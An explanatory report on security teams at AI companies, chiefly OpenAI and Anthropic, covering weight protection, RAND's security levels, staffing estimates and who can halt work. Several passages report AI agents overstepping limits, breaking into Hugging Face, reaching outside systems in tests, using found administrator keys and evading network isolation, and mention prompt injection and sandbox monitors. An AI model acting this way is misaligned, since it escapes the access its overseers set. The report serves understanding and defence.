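# Security teams in AI companies: their size, their authority and their effect on the deployment of agents

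## What does a security team in an AI company do?

A security team is the staff whose main job is to protect a company's systems, data, models and people from theft, intrusion and sabotage. Most of its work in an AI company is similar to that of security teams in banks, hospitals and software firms. The two differences are that an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic owns model weights and runs agents. Model weights are the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or company accounts. The executive responsible for the whole security programme is usually called the chief information security officer, or CISO.

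### Security, safety and alignment

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, separates security from safeguards and alignment. Security work prevents theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models. Safeguards prevent dangerous use of the models, and alignment work tries to ensure that the models do not cause harm on their own. The staff who work on safeguards and alignment are commonly called a safety team. Security and safety can fail separately. For example, a model can teach a customer to culture a pathogen without anyone having broken into the company's systems, and a model that behaves safely can still be stolen.

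Some cases are harder to classify as security or safety problems. OpenAI (2026) runs separate bug bounties for the two, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. The security scheme takes reports of ways to reach data beyond one's permissions, and the safety scheme takes reports of planted text that can hijack another person's agent, provided that the trick works at least half the time. Many security engineers would call the second an ordinary attack, so the line is partly a matter of company convention, and OpenAI's staff may pass reports from one scheme to the other.

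Security, safety and alignment are often counted together for several reasons. Regulators ask for them together. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies describe both safety and security in a single "Safety & Security Framework", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose in summary form. Companies also combine them in their own rules. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which it activated for its most capable models in May 2025, consist of safeguards against misuse and security measures against theft of the weights. Some teams also do both kinds of work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a group in the security department that pursues both intruders and people who misuse the models, while its *Technical Abuse Investigator* advertises a job in a different department that also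 investigates misuse.

One event can be a failure of both security and alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems. It attributes this to a lapse in operational security and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the test environment addresses only the security lapse.

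### What the team protects, and from whom

A security team's first priority is to protect the model's weights, because they are expensive to produce and a thief can copy them. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate that RAND used, generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a trained model cost less than half a cent. A thief would avoid the training cost and would also be free of the company's filters and monitoring.

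Training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge of them is held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The paper mainly recommends compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know any complete method and those who know one do not automatically learn others.

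Security teams also protect more conventional things: source code, customer data, the computing clusters on which models train and run, and staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, collects several reported lapses. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, and in April an unauthorised group reached its unreleased model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The commentary does not report a theft of weights in any of these cases.

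Outside attackers range from bored amateurs to intelligence services. RAND counted 38 ways they might get access to model weights, many of which require no clever programming. These include bribery, extortion, an armed break-in, and a job candidate trained for the role by a foreign service. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are also a large danger. A foreign state's recruiter can pose as a campaigner for slowing AI down to win over an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. Careless employees are a risk too, since a mistake can give an attacker the same access as a bribe.

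Since 2026, the risks a security team handles have included the company's own agents. In August of that year, a month after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Anthropic named "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside theft.

### The usual functions, and one request that passes through them

Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated recruiting guide hosted outside the company's own website, describes nine security groups. Other companies divide the work differently, but the functions are much the same. Access control staff decide which people and programs may reach which systems, and issue their passwords and keys. Infrastructure security staff separate networks from one another, configure cloud accounts and clusters, and limit what traffic may leave. Other staff review code and internal tools for design flaws before release, and check that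 nobody has tampered with software between when an engineer writes it and when it runs.

Detection and response staff collect activity logs, write the rules that raise alarms, investigate those alarms and contain any incidents. Red-teamers attack the company to find weaknesses before real attackers do. OpenAI reported in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that it had hired an outside firm, SpecterOps, to do this continuously across its corporate, cloud and production systems. Insider-risk staff look for people who abuse legitimate access, and work with the legal and personnel departments when they find one. Physical security covers offices and data centres, and at Anthropic also executives, travel and events.

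Suppose a researcher asks for access to a model's weights to study how the model represents false statements. The steps below for handling the request combine controls Anthropic has announced with measures RAND recommends, and a given company may lack some of them.

When a researcher asks for access to a model's weights, the access-control staff first ask whether she needs them. According to RAND, most uses do not require them, because an interface can run the model and return results without letting anyone copy the files. If she does need the weights, a second person has to approve, a rule that Anthropic calls two-party authorisation. Ideally, the permission lapses when the experiment ends. If the account instead has permission all the time, known as standing access, anyone who steals the account can use that permission at any time.

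She then works inside a closed computing environment, because the weights are not kept on her laptop. Infrastructure staff have capped the rate at which data can leave the environment, so copying files as large as the weights is slow. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second (both figures are invented), a full copy takes about 23 days, which leaves time for somebody to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

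An employee's analysis program must be on a list of approved software, and a reviewer checks later changes to it. Detection staff log each of her sessions and compare it with her normal pattern. If she downloads unusual amounts of data in the week before she resigns, the insider-risk staff take over. Red-teamers may already have tried the same route by using a stolen account to pose as an employee. The data centre also needs guards, because someone who steals the drives bypasses much of this security.

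All this takes time, and the delay is called security friction. In another job advertisement, for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, OpenAI asks applicants to "balance preventative controls with user friction". Even specialists disagree about how far to go. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people who can access them is cut to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

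### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used measure of this work, from the same RAND report, rates a system by the attackers it can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers | A measure that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Mandatory external reviews |
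| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the few most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

To build the scale, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and asked experts to rate how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then generally assigned defences against an attack to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system has everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

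RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Their views ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the claim that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first revision of a standard for achieving it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. This is one commentator's estimate, not an audit, but it fits Anthropic's statement that its ASL-3 controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

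The scale also covers less than its name suggests, because it concerns the theft of weights by people and organisations. Some of its measures, such as logging and isolated networks, would help to contain a company's own agents, but a company could reach a respectable level without testing whether its agents can escape containment.

### Why an agent with credentials is different

Security teams give programs identities and credentials, much as they do for employees. The team can work out in advance how an ordinary program will use its identity and credentials. For example, a nightly backup job reads certain files, writes them to a certain disk, and stops with an error message if the disk is full. An engineer can read the code, grant the two permissions it needs, and set an alarm for anything else.

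If an agent is given the same credentials and told to keep the backups running, nobody can predict its next step from the code, because the model chooses each step as it goes. When the disk fills up, the agent may delete old files, or it may find an administrator's key in a configuration file and use it. This example is invented, but Anthropic warns organisations testing its models that agents often look for another way when they cannot complete a task. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or message that it reads, an attack that OpenAI's safety bounty covers. A security team therefore has to base permissions on the worst an agent could do with them, not on what its designers expect it to do.

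In some ways an agent is closer to an employee. It has legitimate access and can work for hours without supervision, and Anthropic calls long-running agents "a new class of identity" in its recruiting guide. But unlike an employee, an agent isn't limited to human speed, can't lose a job or go to prison, and can be run as thousands of copies at once. Anthropic concedes that by spring 2026 it was using agents internally at a scale that traditional methods of access and monitoring were not built for. Monitoring here means recording and checking what people, programs and agents do, so that someone can intervene.

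Anthropic has responded partly with established security measures. It reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Other measures have no close counterpart in ordinary software security. In its test sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside, a classifier now monitors for escape attempts, blocks them before they run and alerts a human. Anthropic also asks testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access, because a model that is told it has no access and then finds a live connection may doubt that the systems in front of it are real.

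### Organisational status

How much of this work gets done depends on the team's status in the company, which includes its resources and its reporting line. Its resources are the people, money and computing power it commands, including any claim on the time of engineers on other teams. Its reporting line is the chain of managers above the CISO. It matters whether that chain includes someone whose main task is to ship products, and whether the CISO can take a problem to the board without that person's consent.

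The third part is the power to delay or stop work, which is easily confused with the right to give advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role. It recommends safeguards for the most capable models, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. RAND recommends more authority from SL4 upwards, where the security team should be "empowered to not compromise security over other stakeholders". Anthropic says its security team used something like that power in April 2026, when it directed a company-wide hardening effort that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary.

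## How many people work on security in AI companies?

No leading AI company appears to publish the size of its security team. In early 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the main developers for figures on their safety staff, and they declined. Three of them then disputed an outside estimate without giving their own number. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of that estimate, job advertisements and a planning figure that Anthropic once gave for itself. Only the planning figure yields a range. If Anthropic still staffed security at the share it thought necessary in 2024, between 265 and 530 of its people worked on security in September 2026. No public evidence supports even so wide a range for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

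### The Glass.ai count

The outside estimate comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that the columnist approached after the companies declined. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. According to the column, which Mint carried in March 2026, the firm found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. That is at most 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff, estimated at 11,000 or more. Glass.ai placed 119 of the 373 at Anthropic, leaving 254 at the other three.

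Glass.ai's count of 373 covers people who align AI tools with human values, keep the tools secure, and stop them from sending users into psychosis. Most of that is the work of a safety team, so the figure is not a count of security staff. The column gives no breakdown, so security staff could be a large or small part of the total. A search built around AI safety also probably misses much of an ordinary security team, such as the people who guard the offices or manage passwords.

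The count has errors in both directions. Glass.ai deliberately used broad criteria and included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties. Bounty participants are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be employees. The search also missed anyone without a public profile. Security staff have a particular reason not to keep one, because RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to get at model weights, and people who advertise that they control access to the weights are easier to find.

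OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic told the columnist that safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not answer. None of the three companies that objected gave its own figure, which would have made the objections more convincing.

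Anthropic's own earlier statements give its complaint some support. In *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a post published shortly before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the company wrote that around 8% of its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas". It expected the proportion to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. Eight per cent of a company with 1,500 employees is 120 people, and Anthropic was almost certainly larger than that by March 2026. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If it grew at a constant rate between those dates, it had roughly 3,200 in March, and 8% of 3,200 is about 260. Either Anthropic had let the share fall by more than half, or Glass.ai missed many people, or "security-adjacent" covers jobs that outsiders would not count as security. The second and third explanations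 seem likelier than the first, but no public information rules any of them out.

The columnist also argues from the size of particular teams. One person was the main author of the long set of moral guidelines that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, and a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding. The columnist takes both as signs that such projects attract more attention than investment. But the protein-folding example weakens this argument, because the team's work earned DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize, which shows that a small research team can succeed. This is harder for a small security team, because much of its work is monitoring every account and every laptop, including through the night. A dozen people, however talented, cannot investigate alarms from thousands of employees while also reviewing code and vetting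 suppliers.

### Anthropic's estimate of 5 to 10%

The best-known figure for how large a security team should be comes from the 2024 version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its "Resourcing" section puts the requirement at roughly 5 to 10% of employees "dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". Anthropic said it was already at 8%, so the estimate was close to its existing practice.

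Anthropic worded the 8% figure as an expectation, so falling to 4% would not by itself have broken the policy. It also left "security-adjacent" undefined, and the controls it planned at the time suggest how broad the term could be. On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) still shows the October 2024 plans, which contain seventeen groups of measures. They include buying laptops from vetted manufacturers, installing software updates, keeping an inventory of every program in use, planting fake model weights to catch intruders, and sweeping rooms for listening devices. In many companies, the IT department does the first two jobs. If Anthropic counted such staff, the 8% described a medium-sized security team plus IT support, rather than a large security team.

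The estimate was for the ASL-3 security standard, which deals mainly with non-state attackers. The standard doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups of similar ability. A company that wanted to keep out the most capable intelligence services would presumably need more people, though Anthropic has not said how many.

Anthropic kept the estimate through the next few revisions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and version 2.2, in force from May 2025, repeats it word for word. In that version, Anthropic also excluded from the policy's scope any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. It reasoned that so few employees could steal the weights that they barely changed the risk. The estimate stayed at 5 to 10% of staff even though the policy now covered fewer adversaries, which suggests that it was a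 rule of thumb and not calculated from the work required.

By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), then at version 3.4, no longer included a staffing share. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, most likely removed it. The changelog describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and records no removal of a staffing estimate in the four small revisions that followed. Anthropic says it dropped detailed lists of future controls because they had proved too rigid. It still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must still ensure that the policy gets "sufficient resources", but outsiders no longer have a number against which to judge what is sufficient.

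### What the share would mean in people

Anthropic disclosed its total headcount in October 2026, when it filed to go public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes the two figures used above, about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, from the registration statement. The newsletter thezvi also gives the 5,300 total, citing page 228 of the filing. That total is consistent with the $6.6 million of revenue per employee that Anthropic reports, which is its twelve-month revenue of $35 billion divided by 5,300.

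| Share of staff | End of 2024 (about 940 employees) | 30 September 2026 (5,300 employees) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 265 |
| 8% | 75 | 424 |
| 10% | 94 | 530 |

To stay within its own range, Anthropic would have had to add between 218 and 436 security and security-adjacent staff in 21 months, or 10 to 21 a month on top of replacing those who left. That pace is demanding because new security employees may need months to learn the systems they protect. Nobody outside the company knows whether it added that many.

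The true share could plausibly have risen or fallen. Some security work grows more slowly than the company does. One team can write the rules for approving software whether 900 people follow them or 5,000. Anthropic has also been hiring heavily in sales, and a new salesperson adds a laptop and an account to protect but seldom needs access to the model weights. On the other hand, Anthropic predicted in 2024 that the share would rise, and its models have since become far more attractive to thieves. Its 2026 policy also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, a level meant to stop most operations by leading intelligence agencies. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations on its own, but if it tried, 5% would probably be a low estimate.

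### What job advertisements can show

Some companies don't disclose how many people they employ in security but do advertise their open security jobs. Researchers have studied these advertisements for signs of strategy, but they may not be a reliable guide to team size.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, using data collected in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The paper gives no share for security jobs, which may be counted in one of the other categories or spread across several.

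Their warnings fully apply to using job advertisements to estimate the size of a security team. An advertisement describes a job that a company wants to fill, not its present staff. A team with twenty openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. One advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none. One can add that a company may post the same advertisement to replace someone who resigned or to expand the team, so a team that is losing people may appear to be growing.

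Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* reports on a second study, which covered about 1,080 job openings, roughly 670 at OpenAI and a little over 400 at Anthropic. The OpenAI figure is plausible, since Denain and Hutcheson found that 21 chip-related openings were 3% of the company's list, which implies about 700. The study describes Anthropic's hiring as spread across AI research, applied research and security, with an emphasis on how models behave and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under Anthropic's own division of labour, most of the work in those two areas belongs to safeguards and alignment rather than security. The article doesn't give a separate count of security jobs at either company.

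Security job openings would be easy to count, but the count would be hard to interpret. If Anthropic hired for security in proportion to its old estimate, 20 to 40 of its roughly 400 openings would be in security. If only ten were, the company might be neglecting security, or it might have recently filled its vacancies. Job titles also complicate the count. OpenAI has misuse investigators both inside and outside its security department, and a count by department would miss those outside it.

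The advertisements are also hard to compare across companies. Pierguido Iezzi of Zenita Group, who discussed the study with Help Net Security, said that his team had built no such dataset for other AI developers and did not believe it could do so with the same rigour, because they publish their openings so differently. Denain and Hutcheson had a similar problem. Google DeepMind's advertisements reveal little about sales because Google's existing sales organisation sells its models. Google's security department presumably spares DeepMind some hiring in the same way. xAI had 27 openings for people who produce and label training data, work that its rivals tend to outsource or to recruit for less visibly. A company that outsourced its night-time monitoring would likewise have no openings for it, and would look less protected than a rival doing the same work with its own staff.

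Job advertisements are better evidence of what a security team does than of its size. Denain and Hutcheson find them most informative about new ventures. When OpenAI advertises for an engineer to detect insider threats, readers learn that the company does this work or plans to, and which skills it thinks the work requires.

### Comparing AI companies with banks and software firms

One way to judge whether 5 to 10% is high is to compare it with the ratio in a bank or an ordinary software company, where security is a mature profession. The comparison is fair only if both ratios count the same kinds of people in the numerator and the denominator, which is hard to ensure.

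A hypothetical bank has 50,000 employees, of whom 5,000 work in technology and 500 in security. A hypothetical AI company has 5,000 employees, of whom 3,000 work in technology and 300 in security. Security staff equal 10% of technology staff at both companies, but they make up 6% of all staff at the AI company and 1% at the bank, because most of the bank's employees work in branches and call centres. An executive could therefore argue that the AI company does no more than the bank or six times as much, depending on the ratio used. Anthropic's estimate is a share of all employees, so it can be compared only with other shares of all employees. Even then, a company made up largely of engineers will look better because of its mix of staff.

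The numerator is as hard to compare as the denominator, because Anthropic's figure includes work adjacent to security. A bank that counted the same way would add its fraud investigators and perhaps some of its compliance staff, who resemble an AI company's misuse investigators more than its network engineers. The 5 to 10% is also one company's expectation for itself at one time, so it cannot represent the AI industry in a comparison with surveys of hundreds of firms.

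Ratios of security staff to developers have a further weakness in AI companies because developers' output has changed so much. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports from the share filing that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers remained a constant share of a workforce that grew more than fivefold, the company would produce about 250 times as much code as before. Code volume is a crude measure of risk, and agents can review some of the code as well as write it. Still, a security engineer who covers twenty developers has a very different workload in 2026 than in 2024.

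### Companies too small for a security team

Neither Glass.ai nor the two studies of job advertisements covered small AI companies, which far outnumber the large developers. These companies often have nobody whose main job is security, because 5 to 10% of a ten-person staff is one person at most. At the same rate, a company of forty would have two to four security staff, who would have to cover everything that nine separate groups do at Anthropic.

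Small security teams have the most difficulty with monitoring. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, and about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Under Anthropic's rule of 5 to 10%, a company needs 50 to 100 employees to have five people in security. A smaller company following the rule could not keep someone on watch at all times, even if its security staff did nothing else. It has to pay another company for monitoring, rely on automatic alarms, or accept that nobody will check for problems until morning.

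How much this matters depends on what the company holds. A start-up that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through an API has no model weights to lose, because those companies store and protect them. But it holds its customers' data, and if it sells agents, those agents may have credentials for its customers' systems. A firm with six employees can run thousands of agents, so the number of staff is a poor guide to the damage one mistake could do.

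A small company that trains its own powerful model is worse placed. Its weights attract the same thieves as a large company's, and it faces the same 38 routes of attack that RAND listed, with fewer people to defend against them. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must supply analyses of their risks, and that they avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. This is reasonable for small developers with modest models, but an exemption based on headcount would also cover those with powerful models, which have valuable weights and the fewest people to protect them.

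### What a headcount leaves out

Even an accurate count of a large company's security team would be a poor guide to how well the company protects itself, because people outside the team do much of the work. Under two-party authorisation, for example, researchers and engineers approve each other's access to weights. Anthropic reported in 2024 that staff took to this readily because they already reviewed each other's work. If 1,000 engineers each spent 2% of their time (an invented figure) on approvals and security reviews, this would equal the work of twenty full-time people, which a count of the team would miss. Anthropic's objection to Glass.ai, that the work is spread across the company, therefore has some merit. But a company can easily make this claim, because shared work is hard to measure and easy to postpone.

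Outside contractors also do some of the security work. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to use a range of external specialists to simulate attacks, alongside an in-house team with expertise in state hacking groups, insider risk, incident response and secure design. Such contractors, including SpecterOps at OpenAI, may be better at simulating attacks than any employee, but company headcounts don't include them.

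The largest omission is probably the cloud providers' staff. thezvi's coverage of the share filing quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft on cloud computing. The guards at those companies' data centres and the engineers who secure their hardware protect Anthropic's models but don't work for Anthropic. A developer that built its own data centres would need to employ many such people itself, so it would report a bigger security team than Anthropic without necessarily being safer.

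The timing of a count can also distort the number. A company that assigns two hundred engineers to security for three months may report a team twice its usual size in the second month and its usual size in the fifth.

### What a comparable disclosure would contain

A comparable disclosure would give the number of people whose main job is security, broken down by function, and the date of the count. It would list adjacent staff separately and say which jobs that category includes. The company should count part-time contributions as fractions, so that an engineer who spends a quarter of her time on security counts as 0.25 and a company that really does spread security work across its staff gets credit for it. It should also list contractors, borrowed engineers and the duties that a cloud provider or parent company performs separately. To put the team's size in proportion, the company would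 report its total staff, its number of engineers and the number of agents it runs with access to important systems, because the security team has to watch those agents too.

A company's disclosure would also have to report what the company had done, not only what it intended. According to the column in Mint, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research when it announced its Superalignment team in 2023, then dissolved the team within a year. Past figures for a series of fixed dates would have revealed such a change even if no journalist had noticed it.

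Companies can fairly object that some of this information would help an attacker. The total number of security staff reveals little, but a spy could use a table showing two people on insider risk, or nobody on duty on Sundays, to decide where to start. Companies could therefore publish the total and the definitions, and give the breakdown to someone bound to keep it confidential. Anthropic might be able to do this through its existing Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months and which describe its security measures, among other things. Outside reviewers may receive a version with almost nothing blacked out and publish their opinion of it. The policy requires that review only when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version, although the trust that elects part of its board can request one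 at any time. Reviewers who had the staffing table could check it against payroll records and duty rosters, which nobody has been able to do with the 8%, the 119 or the companies' assurances that the real numbers are higher.

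## Whom do security teams answer to, and what can they stop?

As far as OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly, neither company's security team can block the release of a model. At OpenAI that power belongs to a committee of the nonprofit board, and a few executives make the daily decisions about security. Anthropic says its security team once directed an effort that took precedence over research, but it has not described this as a permanent right.

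### Advice, delay and veto

A security team has only an advisory role if the person in charge has to hear its objection but may go ahead anyway. It can delay work if its objection stops the work until someone fixes the problem or a superior overrules the team. It has a veto if the work cannot go ahead without its consent.

Suppose a research group plans to start a test on Friday, and the CISO discovers that the sandbox has a route to the internet. If she can only advise, the head of research can start the test anyway. If she can delay, she can hold the test until engineers close the route, unless the head of research persuades the chief executive to overrule her. If she has a veto, even the chief executive cannot start the test. Employees rarely have a true veto because a chief executive can usually dismiss them, so that power tends to belong to boards.

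The scope of the power also matters. A right to block public releases is little use against a danger that arises in internal testing, where the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. The company also needs a technical means of stopping the work quickly, and someone with the authority to use it. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got around its network isolation, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research group never built an off switch.

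### Who decides about security at OpenAI

Dane Stuckey has been OpenAI's CISO since October 2024, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express published in late 2026. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), cites unnamed employees who said that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made many of the daily security decisions. They also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved in security.

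Brockman's public role fits this account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that he presented the company's security plans after the Hugging Face attack. But presenting the plans does not necessarily mean he runs them, and the employees described who makes decisions rather than who manages whom. If Stuckey reports to Brockman, the security chief is one step below the top of the company and has a superior who can settle most disputes with research.

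Altman's distance from security could be useful, since Brockman, as president, may have more time for it. But if a product executive appealed one of Brockman's decisions to Altman, Altman would have to make the final decision without having followed the problem.

In 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, also took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said that in August Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes what seems to be the same effort, but reports only that OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time. Either way, Sottiaux could call on engineers whom a CISO would normally have to borrow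 from other teams. It is unclear whether Stuckey could overrule him if securing a system would delay a product.

OpenAI's safety team has a separate chain of command from its security team. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who led the safety team, announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over. *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, says that the team now answers to Amelia (Mia) Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The researchers who assess dangerous capabilities also report to Jain, according to a company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

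An agent that escapes from its sandbox is therefore a problem for several executives. Stuckey and Brockman are responsible for the network it crossed, Sottiaux's initiative covers the internal systems it might reach, and Glaese and Jain deal with the model's tendency to escape. This split makes sense because each part requires different skills. But each executive may assume another has the authority to stop the test, or a researcher who notices something odd may not know whom to tell.

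### The insider-risk layoffs of 2025

In 2025 the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, and OpenAI confirmed this to the outlet. The company said it needed the changes to adapt to the wider set of threats it faced as it grew, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which relays the report.

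That explanation could describe either a cut or a reorganisation in which people with other skills replaced those who left. Zafar's article gives neither the number dismissed nor the size of the team afterwards, so it is unclear which happened. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI still lists screening of employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity, among its defences against insiders.

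In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No public evidence connects the incident to the layoffs. The recorder was concealed in toilet paper, and a fully staffed team might also have missed it.

The layoffs raise a question about authority, because the executives a security team may have to oppose also set its budget. A CISO who can go to the board without their consent could at least report a cut. Without that access, the CISO might have to accept the cut or resign.

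### OpenAI's review bodies

OpenAI's formal reviews began mainly as a way to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, with less attention to the company's own security. Under the first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, a specialist team, which then had four members including its head, sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group passed its recommendations to Altman and the board, according to a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore. Altman and his colleagues made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) adds that OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below "critical".

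The Safety Advisory Group still only advises, but the written rules give its advice more weight than an ordinary employee's memo. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before a system with "High" capability is deployed, and requires them during development too for a system with "Critical" capability. An executive who wants to override the group therefore has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, and cannot just cite a deadline.

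OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar system of gates. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If "may" is deliberate, some models can pass a gate without the group seeing them. It may just be loose drafting in a blog post, but a rule about who can stop a model should make clear whether the group's review is required.

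The CISO's formal role is small. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the CISO as one of seven people or bodies who may propose changes to it, along with the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. The legal department runs the process. The right to propose changes is advisory, and it is a slow way to influence a test that is only days away.

#### The board's Safety and Security Committee

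The board committee has much more power, which it gained in stages. When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee, its task was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four leaders. Matt Knight, then head of security, was also a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model*. The head of security could therefore contribute to the committee's recommendations, but so could Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee might need to question.

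Altman left the committee later in 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he said the committee could request delays to a release until the company met certain conditions. The article describes a stronger power, to halt releases.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee part of their terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, says that the committee can require safeguards up to and including halting a release. The corporation's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

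On paper, the committee has a veto. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI's executives may respect the committee, or it may never have asked for anything they were determined to refuse. The veto's strength will be clear only if the committee blocks a model that the company badly wants to release.

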